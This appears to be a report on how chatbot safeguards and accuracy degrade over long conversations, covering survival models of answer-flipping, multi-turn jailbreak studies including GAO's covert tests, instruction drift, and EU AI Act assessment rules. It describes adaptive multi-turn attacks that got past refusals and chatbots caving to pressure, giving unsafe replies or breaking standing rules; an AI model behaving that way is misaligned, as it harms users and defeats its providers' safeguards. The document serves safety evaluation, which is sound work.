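The researchers fitted these models on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the rest. They measured ranking with the C-index, which is the share of pairs in which the model assigned the higher risk to the conversation that failed first, counting only pairs where that order is known. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Two of the accelerated-failure-time models did best, with 0.874. The Cox models reached 0.861 and 0.868, and the forest 0.845.

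A model can rank conversations well and still give badly wrong probabilities. The Brier score checks the probabilities by measuring the squared error of each prediction. If a model gives a conversation an 80% chance of staying correct through round 4, the squared error is 0.2² = 0.04 if it does and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The integrated Brier score averages these errors over the rounds, and lower is better. The best value was 0.175, from an accelerated-failure-time model that let the effect of changing messages differ between chatbots.

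Predicting 50% every time would give a Brier score of 0.25. The Cox models did worse, at 0.343 and 0.344, so beating them by a wide margin is a modest achievement. One accelerated-failure-time model scored 0.000 at round 8, which means almost no error. A genuine forecast is unlikely to be that accurate, and the score more likely comes from how the researchers summarised or scored the conversations.

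Both measures rate the statistical models' predictions rather than the chatbot's safety. A statistical model could score very well on both even if the chatbot nearly always fails.

### Does accumulated drift protect a chatbot?

Li, Krishnan and Padman measured how much the conversation changed using software that turns each message into a list of numbers, with similar lists for messages of similar meaning. They measured an abrupt shift as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists for two successive user messages, so the shift is zero if the lists point in the same direction. Cumulative drift is the sum of these shifts so far.

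Abrupt shifts were associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, each one-unit increase in the measure of abrupt shifts multiplied the hazard by an estimated 4.7 or so in the Cox model. Cumulative drift appeared to have the opposite effect, lengthening the time to failure by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, depending on the chatbot. The researchers concluded that chatbots adapt to conversations that change gradually. They argued that the effect was real because it appeared in both the Cox and accelerated-failure-time models.

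Survivorship could produce the same pattern without any adaptation. The accelerated-failure-time models used summaries of each conversation's drift, and cumulative drift can only grow. A conversation that lasted eight rounds therefore had more time to accumulate drift than one that failed at round 2. Similarly, patients who live longer collect more prescriptions, even if the prescriptions don't extend their lives.

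The Cox models largely avoid this error because they compare conversations at the same round, but the mixture problem can still affect them. If a conversation has reached round 6 despite several large shifts, the chatbot was probably confident in its answer from the start. The researchers adjusted for subject, difficulty and chatbot, but four broad levels of difficulty can't capture how confident a particular chatbot is in a particular answer. If survivorship affects both kinds of model, their agreement is not evidence against it.

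Another result in the study conflicts with a protective effect, and the researchers don't explain how the two fit together. They described the high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift. Its median survival was 4.2 rounds, compared with 7.8 or more for the low-risk group.

The abrupt shifts also stayed within one topic, because every follow-up came from a set of eight templates and concerned the same original question. They were unlike a patient's turn from blood pressure tablets to holiday plans. A large shift might mean that the user had gone from asking "Are you sure?" to proposing a specific wrong answer, and the proposal itself could be what made the chatbot give in.

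An experiment could settle more of this by assigning early changes of topic at random, many in some conversations and few in others, and then applying the same pressure to all of them. The early changes would have to be so mild that hardly any conversation failed before the pressure began, because otherwise the testers would again be comparing only the conversations that had survived.

The researchers also used their model as an alarm that estimates the chance of failure within the next two rounds. On 140 held-out conversations, it gave at least one warning before 76% of the failures, typically two rounds ahead, and raised false alarms in 19% of the conversations that stayed correct. A simple threshold on drift caught 62% of the failures and raised false alarms in 32% of the correct conversations. They ran this test on finished conversations, and the model's description suggests that its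 inputs included summaries of the whole conversation. A live alarm would not have such summaries, so it could do worse.

### From eight rounds to a hundred turns

Every conversation ended by round 8, so the data contain no information about later hazards. If a provider fitted one of these curves to the eight rounds and used it to estimate the failure rate at turn 100, the answer would depend almost entirely on the choice of curve.

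Two of the curves in the study, the Weibull and the log-logistic, ranked conversations equally well. A Weibull hazard always rises, always falls or stays constant, whereas a log-logistic hazard can rise and then fall. If 4% of conversations have failed by round 4 and 12% by round 8, either curve can match both figures exactly. But at round 100, the log-logistic curve would leave about 9% of conversations without a failure, and the Weibull curve about 0.03%.

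More data from the first eight rounds would narrow the uncertainty about those rounds but not about later ones. In a longer conversation, the application may start to drop or summarise old messages, and the user may stop arguing and ask about something else. Li, Krishnan and Padman list the eight-round limit and the single family of pressure messages among their study's limitations. To estimate the hazard at turn 50, testers need conversations that long, as in one experiment that ran to 101 messages, and enough of them for a useful confidence bound.

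### A formula for the tipping point

Johnson and Huo, two physicists at George Washington University, have tried to predict failures from a model's internal calculations instead of counting them. *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI* (*Patterns*, October 2026) gives a formula for the point at which a model's output changes from good to bad. It expands on their *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (2025), which gave an earlier version of the formula for a single component of a language model.

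Inside a language model, every piece of text corresponds to a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The dot product of two vectors, written with a dot between them, is large when they are long and point in similar directions. Johnson and Huo average the vectors of six good answers to get B and of six bad answers to get D. For a conversation made up of pieces with vectors P, they estimate the number of good tokens before the first bad one as

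n* = Σ (P·B − P·D) exp(P·B/τ) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/τ)]

rounded up to a whole number and never below zero. The sum runs over the pieces of the conversation, and τ is a scaling constant fixed by the model's design.

The signs of the top and bottom of the fraction matter most. If the prompt overlaps more with the bad answers than with the good ones, the top is negative and the output is bad from the start. If it overlaps more with the good answers, the output starts well, and the bottom determines whether it later turns bad. In an example from the paper, B·B is 0.64 and B·D is 0.72, so each good token adds more support for the bad answer than for another good one, and the output eventually tips. If B·B were larger than B·D, the output could stay good indefinitely. Earlier messages that resemble the bad answers make the output tip sooner.

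The researchers tested the formula on six models: GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT-125m and OPT-350m from Meta. These models are old and very small by current standards, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The prompts were questions such as whether the Earth is flat or vaccines are dangerous. In 16 of 18 cases, the formula correctly predicted whether the output would turn bad immediately or later. Always guessing "immediately" would have been right in 13, so the formula's advantage is three cases. Johnson and Huo's *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior* (2026) adds Pythia-12B, which has 12 billion parameters, and reports 19 correct predictions out of 21.

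Wei Xing, a lecturer in AI at the University of Sheffield, objects in Live Science's *Simple math can predict when AI is about to go rogue* that the simplified model can't represent safety training and that the results are too weak to support the conclusions. Johnson replies that the tested models have the same basic design as the leading ones. Even if they do, safety training exists to change which answers a model favours, so a test without it is weak evidence about a commercial chatbot. Johnson and Huo could not test ChatGPT or Claude because outsiders have no access to the necessary vectors, according to Nautilus' *A Recipe for Stopping AI from Going Rogue*. A certifier would need the provider's cooperation. The formula also works less well when several answers compete or when the meaning depends on a "not".

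A more basic obstacle for the clinic is that the formula counts tokens within a reply, whereas h(t) describes the risk from one turn to the next. Johnson and Huo did extend the idea to whole conversations, and tested some of its consequences on 207,443 chatbot replies to 19 people who reported psychological harm. Undesirable replies were more likely when a larger share of the earlier conversation was undesirable (an odds ratio of 4.7, where 1 means no association) and when the user's last message was undesirable (2.7). The length of the conversation so far made no clear difference (1.04).

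The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that length alone makes chatbots less reliable. The analysis used labels on the messages rather than the models' vectors, so it did not test the formula. It also counted every undesirable reply, including those that followed an earlier one, so it did not estimate the hazard of a first failure. Because the analysis held undesirable content constant, length could still matter indirectly if longer conversations accumulate more of that content. Even if length had no effect on the risk that the next reply fails, the share of conversations with at least one failure would still grow with every turn, as it does for the chatbot with a constant hazard of 0.2%.

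## What tests of longer conversations have found

Few researchers have tested conversations long enough to show how often a chatbot fails at turn 50. Salmani and Lewis describe the usual multi-turn safety test as a prepared dialogue of three to ten turns. Many tests also simulate a user who is attacking the chatbot, whereas most of the clinic's patients only want help. The evidence is therefore strongest for short attacks, weaker for long ones and weakest for ordinary long conversations.

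### Short attacks on commercial models

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts designed to draw a prohibited answer. They also ran a separate set of 1,456 conversations in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies, which produced 6,986 attacks across the 15 models. For both tests they report an attack success rate, the share of deliberate attempts that draw a prohibited answer by the study's own rule. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems and benefits if buyers conclude that models need extra protection. Their report also directs readers to Cisco's own ranking of models.

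| Model | Success rate, single prompts | Success rate, attacks in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

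Nova 2 Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning looked equally safe in single-prompt tests, but in conversation, attacks succeeded 8% of the time against Nova and 88% of the time against Grok. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also had almost the same single-prompt results, but attacks in conversation succeeded more than twice as often against GPT-5.4. It also did worse in conversation than its smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, which each had an attack success rate of about 12%.

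All three Nova models did better in conversation than on single prompts, but conversation didn't necessarily make them safer. The single prompts and the conversations used different techniques, and Cisco's team deliberately included prompts with high success rates. The Nova models may be weak against the wording tricks in the single-prompt set. For the same reason, the 55-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro can't be attributed entirely to the extra turns. To isolate their effect, a tester would have to make the same request once on its own and once at the end of a conversation.

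The comparison between the two versions of Grok is cleaner because the tests were otherwise identical. Reasoning is a setting that makes the model write out intermediate steps before it answers. The success rate of attacks in conversation was 45 percentage points lower with reasoning switched on. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* reports that this difference did not appear in any of the public benchmarks or model descriptions the researchers reviewed. This is one result for one model, and reasoning may help other models less. Still, a certificate that named only "Grok 4.1 Fast" would cover both versions, despite their very different failure rates.

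The clinic can't use these figures to work out what share of conversations included a failure, because Conley and Chang count each attack separately and there were about 4.8 attacks per conversation. If every conversation contained a similar number, at least one attack could have succeeded against GPT-5.4 in anywhere from about 25% to 100% of conversations.

The small differences between the better models mean little. With roughly 466 attacks per model, a success rate of 12% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and probably more, because attacks in the same conversation aren't independent. Seven of the 15 models, including all five Claude models, fall between 11% and 17%. Results for particular subjects are even less reliable, because most subjects had only five attacks per model. Across all models, the success rate ranged from 3.7% for bomb threats to 61.3% for murder.

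Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Chang told Help Net Security that such additions reduce the risk but don't remove it. That is plausible, but a seller of such additions would be expected to say so, and this study didn't measure their effect. The team's earlier study of eight openly available models found the same weakness. According to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*, attack success rates in conversation ranged from 26% to 93%, two to ten times the single-prompt rates.

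### Covert tests of finished products

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested the versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that the public uses. It reported the results in *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (October 2026). According to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026), investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about an explosive device and two to one about the electrical grid. Safeguards responded in all four chatbots, for example with refusals, but each chatbot then supplied usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. GAO withheld the prompts and methods.

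The investigators began with ready-made prompts from NIST, the research organisation MITRE and academic studies, according to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's account of the report. Those prompts failed on all four chatbots. The investigators then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and these worked. A certifier who had used only the ready-made prompts would probably have passed all four. Adapting to the replies made a similar difference in Tang and colleagues' test of false beliefs.

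OpenAI's response to GAO shows why it matters whether testers judge single replies or whole conversations. The company reviewed 325 ChatGPT responses from the tests and found that three, less than 1%, fell short of its current policy, Brinsa reports. GAO still judged the plans from its tests largely viable. OpenAI checked whether each reply broke its rules, while GAO considered whether a person could use the information as a whole, and many permissible replies can add up to a usable plan. The investigators had also added outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI objected that GAO didn't consistently separate these from ChatGPT's contributions, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

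OpenAI also sent the requests behind the 325 responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model and reported that this model generally refused more often or offered safer alternatives. GAO's report contains no independent check of that assessment. Even if it is right, it is little evidence of how the model would handle a new attacker, because the investigators had written their follow-ups in response to an older model's answers, and a person who met new refusals would write different follow-ups.

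GAO's tests showed that a persistent person using common techniques could get past the safeguards of four leading products. WFTV's *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not dispute that a determined tester can do this through misrepresentation. The tests don't provide a failure rate, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials to reach statistical significance or compare the companies. GAO limited the tests by hours rather than turns, so the results don't show whether safeguards failed early or late in a conversation. GAO also did not test whether the chatbots helped an attacker more than an ordinary web search would, and some of the material they produced was wrong, including maps with misplaced roads.

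### Fifty turns with one harmful aim

Salmani and Lewis followed attacks for much longer. They tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Google's Gemma-4-26B, all of which anyone can download and run. They used two opening requests, one for medical guidance that should come from a professional, such as doses, and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played the user and kept pursuing the opening request without special jailbreak techniques. Meta's Llama Guard 4, an automatic classifier, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

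The researchers number user messages and chatbot replies in a single sequence starting from 0, so the replies they report at depths 11 and 101 are the chatbot's 6th and 51st.

| Model | Aim | Safe replies, turn 1 | Turn 6 | Turn 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
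| Gemma-4-26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The figures for turn 6 come from an exhaustive test. At every step, the model produced two alternative replies and the simulated user two alternative messages, so each opening request branched into 2,048 conversations. The researchers did this ten times for each model and aim. Because the number of branches doubles with each message, they couldn't do the same up to turn 51 and instead ran 2,500 unbranched conversations for each model and aim.

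The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points in the first five turns after the opening and by only another 16 to 23 over the next 45. A six-turn test with an attacker this persistent would have revealed a serious weakness, but it would have missed the further decline by turn 51, when Gemma gave a safe reply to the medical request about one time in seven.

Salmani and Lewis didn't publish the conversation failure rate, but it can't be lower than the share of unsafe replies at any single turn. So by turn 51, it was at least 56% for the best combination of model and aim and at least 85% for the worst, and it could have been much higher.

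The study used only two harmful requests, and all 2,500 conversations for a given model and aim began with the same one. Its results are therefore precise but cover very few situations. Each starting rate in the branching test is also uncertain because it is based on only 20 replies, two first replies from each of ten trees. A model could give 20 safe replies out of 20 even if its true failure rate were above 10%. The later drops are far too large for this uncertainty to change the overall result.

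Having one model play both sides also makes the three models hard to compare. Gemma may have scored low because it was the weakest at refusing, or because it was the best at playing an attacker. The researchers say they didn't intend to rank the models. They also acknowledge that other classifiers or human reviewers might label partial help and ambiguous refusals differently. Labels for medical replies seem especially likely to differ, because the clinic's chatbot may be supposed to explain a dose that a general chatbot should leave to a doctor.

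### Why safe replies became rarer

The earlier evidence, on pressured answers over eight rounds, suffered from survivorship bias. Salmani and Lewis avoided this by continuing every long conversation to turn 51. Their later rates therefore don't come from a selected group, so something about the conversations themselves must have changed.

The share of safe replies kept falling in the later turns, even though the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as milder on average. The fall is therefore unlikely to be due to the simulated user becoming more extreme. If each reply depended only on the latest message, the share should have recovered, so the earlier conversation probably played a part.

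The accumulated conversation history may contribute to unsafe answers in a simple way. A message such as "And after that?" looks harmless to a classifier that evaluates it alone, but in context it is a request for the next piece of whatever came before. A chatbot that answers it unsafely may have interpreted the reference correctly, and its tendency to refuse may be no weaker than it was ten turns earlier. Salmani and Lewis don't claim that the history is the only cause.

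Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concession stays in its input and makes the next one more likely. This fits Johnson and Huo's analysis of real chats, in which undesirable replies tended to follow undesirable messages. Salmani and Lewis also mention that models use information unevenly across a long input and tend to accommodate a user's position. Their experiment can't separate these explanations because the number of turns, the user's pressure and the model's concessions all increased together.

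A tester could separate the effect of the chatbot's earlier concessions from the effect of length by editing the conversations. One version would keep the unsafe replies up to turn 30, and another would replace them with refusals. In both, the user would then make the same self-contained request. If the chatbot gave in more often in the first version, its earlier concessions would be part of the cause. A third version, with 30 turns of harmless conversation before the request, would show the effect of length alone.

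If a chatbot's earlier concessions lead to later unsafe replies, providers could prevent many of them by ending a conversation after the first unsafe reply. If length itself weakens the safeguards, providers would have to limit or shorten conversations even when nothing had gone wrong. With either measure, each additional turn would still add some risk.

### Ordinary users with a standing instruction

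Tests of cooperative conversations have found much smaller declines. In Zhu and Yuan's test of standing instructions, average success hardly changed up to turn 12, and the follow-up with six models found only a small, uncertain drop by turn 50.

A separate pilot gives more reason for concern. Zhu and Yuan ran 40 scenarios to turn 50 with three models chosen for their very different scores. Between turns 20 and 50, success fell from 100% to 95% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, from 92.5% to 82.5% for GPT-5.4 and from 47.5% to 32.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4's drop, however, amounts to only four replies out of 40. In the six-model follow-up, GPT-5.4 scored 91.7% (one failure in 12) at both turn 12 and turn 50. Together, the two experiments suggest that some models get slightly worse over 50 turns of normal use, but they don't show by how much.

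Some failures are obvious. In one example, the user said never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later GPT-5.4 suggested headphones costing $349. Other failures may have little to do with conversation length. In the six-model follow-up, the models could restate every numerical rule at turn 50 but obeyed only 79% of them. All five failures involved counting something within the reply. The follow-up had no probe before turn 12, so it can't show whether the same models would have miscounted at the start.

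Zhu and Yuan's main claim is that models usually remember a rule when they break it, but their results don't fully agree on this. In the main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro could restate the rule in 43 of its 47 failures. In a smaller check with ten conversations per model, Gemini never restated the rule and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so once. Claude still followed the rule in six of its ten conversations, and in at least one case it had refused to reveal the instruction rather than forgotten it. The way testers ask a model to recall a rule may therefore affect the result a lot.

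There are other reasons to treat the exact figures with caution. The paper's overall score for GPT-5.4 Mini is 98.4%, but the scores it lists for the five types of rule average 89%. The published rate for Gemini at turn 12 is 54% of 25 replies, which would be 13.5 replies, an impossible count. GPT-5.4, one of the tested models, was also the main judge, although it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 93.3% of a sample. The broad finding that results vary far more between models than between turns doesn't depend on these details.

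Repeating the rule after a failure often helped. It fully restored compliance in 53% of Gemini's cases and in 67% to 100% of cases for the other models that had failed. This suggests that reminders could be a simple safeguard for rules that never change, such as the clinic's rule about stopping medicines. A chatbot tested with reminders is also, in effect, a different product from one tested without them.

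The much larger losses on tasks explained bit by bit appeared even in two-turn conversations, so they have more to do with how users divide up a task than with how long the conversation is. Those studies didn't test whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice to an ordinary user after fifty turns.

### People in distress

Some patients who write every evening may be in serious distress, and an unsafe reply could matter most for them. Salmani and Lewis mention two people who died by suicide after using companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months. They note that the legal and press accounts don't establish that the chatbots caused the deaths. These accounts can justify testing long conversations, but they can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because nobody knows how many similar conversations went safely.

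Providers have far more data. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. In May 2026, it reported improvements of 50% for suicide and self-harm and 16% for harm to others. Without the underlying rates, these percentages don't show how many responses are still unsafe. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30%, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe.

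The 50% figure limits how high the earlier version's rate of safe responses could have been. No rate can exceed 100%, so if the share of safe responses in the self-harm test rose by half, it was at most 66.7% before the update. In that case, at least a third of ChatGPT's responses in the test fell short of what OpenAI intended. The same reasoning puts the earlier rate for harm to others at no more than about 86%. If OpenAI meant 50 percentage points, the earlier self-harm rate was at most 50%. These limits would not apply if OpenAI meant that unsafe responses had fallen by 50%, but it described the change as an improvement in "safe-response performance".

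OpenAI built the tests from difficult cases, so the one-third failure rate doesn't mean that a third of real conversations about self-harm went wrong. The company describes such situations as rare.

OpenAI also tested warning signs spread over separate conversations. With GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model in ChatGPT, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the short safety notes that carry information between conversations scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because an inaccurate note could lead the chatbot to treat a harmless user as dangerous, or could leave out a real warning sign. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without this information. This suggests that general quality did not suffer,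 but an average preference could easily miss a small number of needless refusals.

A poor result against attackers may be enough for the clinic to reject a chatbot, especially if a patient might be determined to obtain a dangerous dose. Even after a good result, the clinic would need more evidence before accepting one, because none of these tests measured how often ordinary patients receive dangerous advice within 60 turns.

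## What the EU AI Act requires of a chatbot before release

Under the EU AI Act, whether anyone has to assess a chatbot before it reaches the market depends mainly on what the provider intends it for. The same language model could run inside a companion app that nobody has to assess, a recruitment tool that its own provider assesses, and a medical device that an outside body assesses.

The Act requires a conformity assessment only for systems it classes as high-risk. A chatbot can be high-risk because its purpose is among the uses listed in Annex III, such as ranking job applicants. It can also be high-risk because it is a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if those laws require a third-party assessment of the product. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed many of the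 details and most of the dates.

| System | Assessment before release | Who carries it out | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion chatbot with no high-risk use | None | Nobody | Never |
| Chatbot that ranks job applicants | Internal control | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Companion chatbot that recognises emotions from the user's voice | Internal control or outside assessment | The provider, if it applies harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
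| Chatbot that is a high-risk medical device | The procedure in medical-device law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually a notified body | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose model beneath any of them | None | Nobody | Never; separate duties apply |

### A companion chatbot

A company whose app offers friendly conversation every evening and has no high-risk purpose can release it without a conformity assessment, although some of its users may be as distressed as the clinic's patients. The Act requires providers to mark text, images and sound as artificially generated, but this has no bearing on whether the reply at turn 60 is safe. Companies whose products were on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement.

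From 2 December 2026, a new European Union rule bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers products built for that purpose, as well as products that lack adequate safeguards and for which such output is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". According to the regulation's explanatory recitals, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get round them without significant technical changes.

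Asking again requires no technical change. A companion chatbot that refused to produce such an image at turn 1 but regularly produced one at turn 40 would therefore seem to break the rule, so its provider has good reason to test long conversations. But the ban covers only these two kinds of material, and no outside body checks compliance before release.

Authorities can act once the app is in use. If the same company, or the same group of companies, built both the app and the model, the European Commission's AI Office normally supervises the app. The Office can order the company to give access to the system, explain it and keep data, and it can appoint independent experts. It could use these powers to have somebody hold sixty-turn conversations with the app. If the company built the app on another firm's model, a national authority is usually responsible, unless the app is part of a very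 large online platform.

European product law already gives these authorities a reason to consider prolonged use. It defines a product "presenting a risk" as one that could harm people's health or safety, among other interests, to an unreasonable degree under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use, "including the duration of use". This definition comes from the Union's general regulation on market surveillance, and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, an online shop's page for a draft European standard on logging, reproduces it. The legislators were probably thinking more about physical wear than about chatbot safeguards weakening, but a chatbot that becomes dangerous after an hour's conversation fits the wording.

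### A chatbot with a high-risk purpose

A company that sells a chatbot for ranking job applicants must carry out a conformity assessment, but it can do this without an outside body. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require an outside assessment. These include systems that recognise emotions, so a companion app that judged a user's mood from their voice could need one, but an app that only read typed messages would not. According to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering, even the provider of a biometric system can do its own assessment if it has applied the relevant harmonised standards.

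In *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025) criticise this reliance on providers and call for mandatory, periodic independent audits. Two of them work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing and certification company that could gain business from such a rule. Their objection is still reasonable, because a provider that chooses its own test, runs it and judges the result has little incentive to extend the test to the turn where its product starts to fail.

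The clinic's chatbot could follow the medical route if the provider intends it to recommend doses, since it would then probably be a medical device. It may not be one if it is intended only to explain opening hours and leaflets. A notified body assesses most devices that recommend doses. The provider then follows the procedure in medical-device law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements, including its quality-management rules.

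Some product laws let manufacturers avoid outside assessment by applying harmonised standards. Under the Omnibus, a manufacturer can use that option for a high-risk AI product only if it has also applied harmonised standards, or specifications adopted by the Commission, covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The robustness standard is missing, so manufacturers can't use the option for these products until that standard or a Commission substitute is available.

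The European Union has also made the medical route less predictable. The Commission can limit the AI Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and robustness, for products whose own product law already gives at least equivalent protection. It must specify these cases by 2 August 2027, so nobody can yet say exactly what a notified body will examine in a medical chatbot in 2028.

A chatbot that only helps people use another product is harder to classify. Under the amended rules, software used solely for user assistance or convenience, with no safety aspect, is not a safety component, but software whose failure would endanger health or safety still is. For example, a chatbot that answers nurses' questions about an infusion pump could explain the menus correctly for thirty turns and then give a dangerous flow rate, which would endanger patients. A provider that had tested only short exchanges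 might have classified this chatbot as a convenience.

Notified bodies must also show they are competent to assess this kind of technology. The Omnibus introduces codes that define which systems each body can assess. One code covers generative AI, including systems built on general-purpose models. It doesn't distinguish chatbots from image generators, so a body designated under it may never have evaluated a long conversation.

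### What a provider has to show under Article 15

Article 15 is the main provision on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of all three and to perform consistently throughout its life cycle. It also calls for resilience to errors that arise when a system interacts with people, including in conversation.

But a life cycle is much longer than a conversation. The draft logging standard defines it as the period from a system's inception to its retirement. A chatbot could get the same score on an annual test of single questions for five years and still give dangerous advice at turn 50 of a conversation every day. Its provider could call that record consistent over the life cycle, because the Act sets neither a number of turns nor a tolerated failure rate. According to the Commission, as cited by Berendt and colleagues, such gaps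 exist because the Act specifies the required results and leaves the technical solutions to standards and codes of practice.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a paper on assessing robustness under the Act, argues that a provider has to specify which aspect of performance should remain stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and in what environment it operates, because robustness isn't a fixed property of a system. These details correspond closely to the requirement and the conversation profile in the five-part claim. The paper finds that the planned standards don't offer this level of detail because they aim to cover all sectors. It proposes several layers of standards instead, with tests and measures that depend on the use. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also see a gap between the law's terms and those of machine-learning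 research, and try to bridge it.

The cybersecurity requirement is more specific but covers less of the problem. CEN-CENELEC are drafting a standard, prEN 18282, on attacks such as tampering with training data and sending inputs designed to make a model err. Fifty messages from a determined attacker might count as such inputs. A frightened patient who keeps asking whether to stop her tablets is not an attacker, so her conversation falls under the accuracy and robustness requirements. The Omnibus also lets some providers meet the cybersecurity requirement by complying with the Union's separate law on products with digital elements, but this doesn't establish that the chatbot is accurate or robust.

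### Updates and checks after release

A high-risk system already on the market on the relevant date, 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, is exempt from these rules unless its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A provider could therefore release a recruitment chatbot in November 2027 and, if it left the design alone, sell it in 2031 without ever assessing it under the Act. Few chatbots stay unchanged for that long, but somebody would have to decide whether a new model version or a different way of summarising old messages is a significant change.

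VDE notes that a system that has already passed an assessment needs a new one after a substantial modification, unless the provider determined and documented the change in advance. The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers changes that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its first assessment and that either affect compliance or alter the intended purpose. The draft logging standard repeats this definition with small edits.

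Whether a change affects compliance may depend on turns that the provider has never tested. Suppose the provider shortens the automatic summaries that replace old messages. The first ten turns don't change, because the software hasn't summarised anything yet. At turn 45, the chatbot no longer receives a patient's earlier remark that she takes a blood thinner, and it recommends a painkiller that could make her bleed. A provider that repeated its ten-turn test would find no difference and conclude that it didn't need a new assessment.

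The exception for planned changes could widen this gap. A provider might document in advance that it will replace the model every few months. If the plan only announces the replacements, the product could become a different one without another assessment. An assessor should therefore insist that the plan also commit the provider to repeating the same long-conversation test after each replacement, with a limit on how much the failure rate can rise.

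Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release, report serious incidents, and include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a binding template for these plans, so that each provider could fit the plan to its own organisation. The Commission must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties apply. Including a line in the template for recording failures by conversation turn could do a lot of good.

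The draft logging standard, which CEN-CENELEC sent out for comment in May 2026, would require automatic logs that help providers monitor the system after release and identify risky situations or substantial modifications. Where harm is irreversible, providers would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm. The draft also states that events can form a sequence or a causal chain, which fits a chatbot failure that began at turn 3 and appeared at turn 43. However, its opening examples of events are things like temperature readings, processor load and changes in accuracy.

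### The model underneath

Companies that make general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude, have separate duties under the Act, which have applied since August 2025. The Commission alone supervises these models. The duties don't include a conformity assessment, so a provider has no AI Act certificate for its model to give a clinic that asks for one.

Model makers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission has endorsed and describes as voluntary, to help them comply. A company can rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate, but following one doesn't bring a presumption of conformity, a legal advantage that the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Act allows harmonised standards for general-purpose models, but the Commission says the ones now in preparation are for high-risk systems.

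Even a hundred-turn test of the model would not answer the clinic's question, because the model is only one part of the chatbot. The company that assembles the chatbot has to test the complete product, and it may need help from the company that made the model.

The Omnibus strengthened the right of a high-risk system's provider to get help from its suppliers, including the maker of the model. The provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaking these rules can now lead to a fine.

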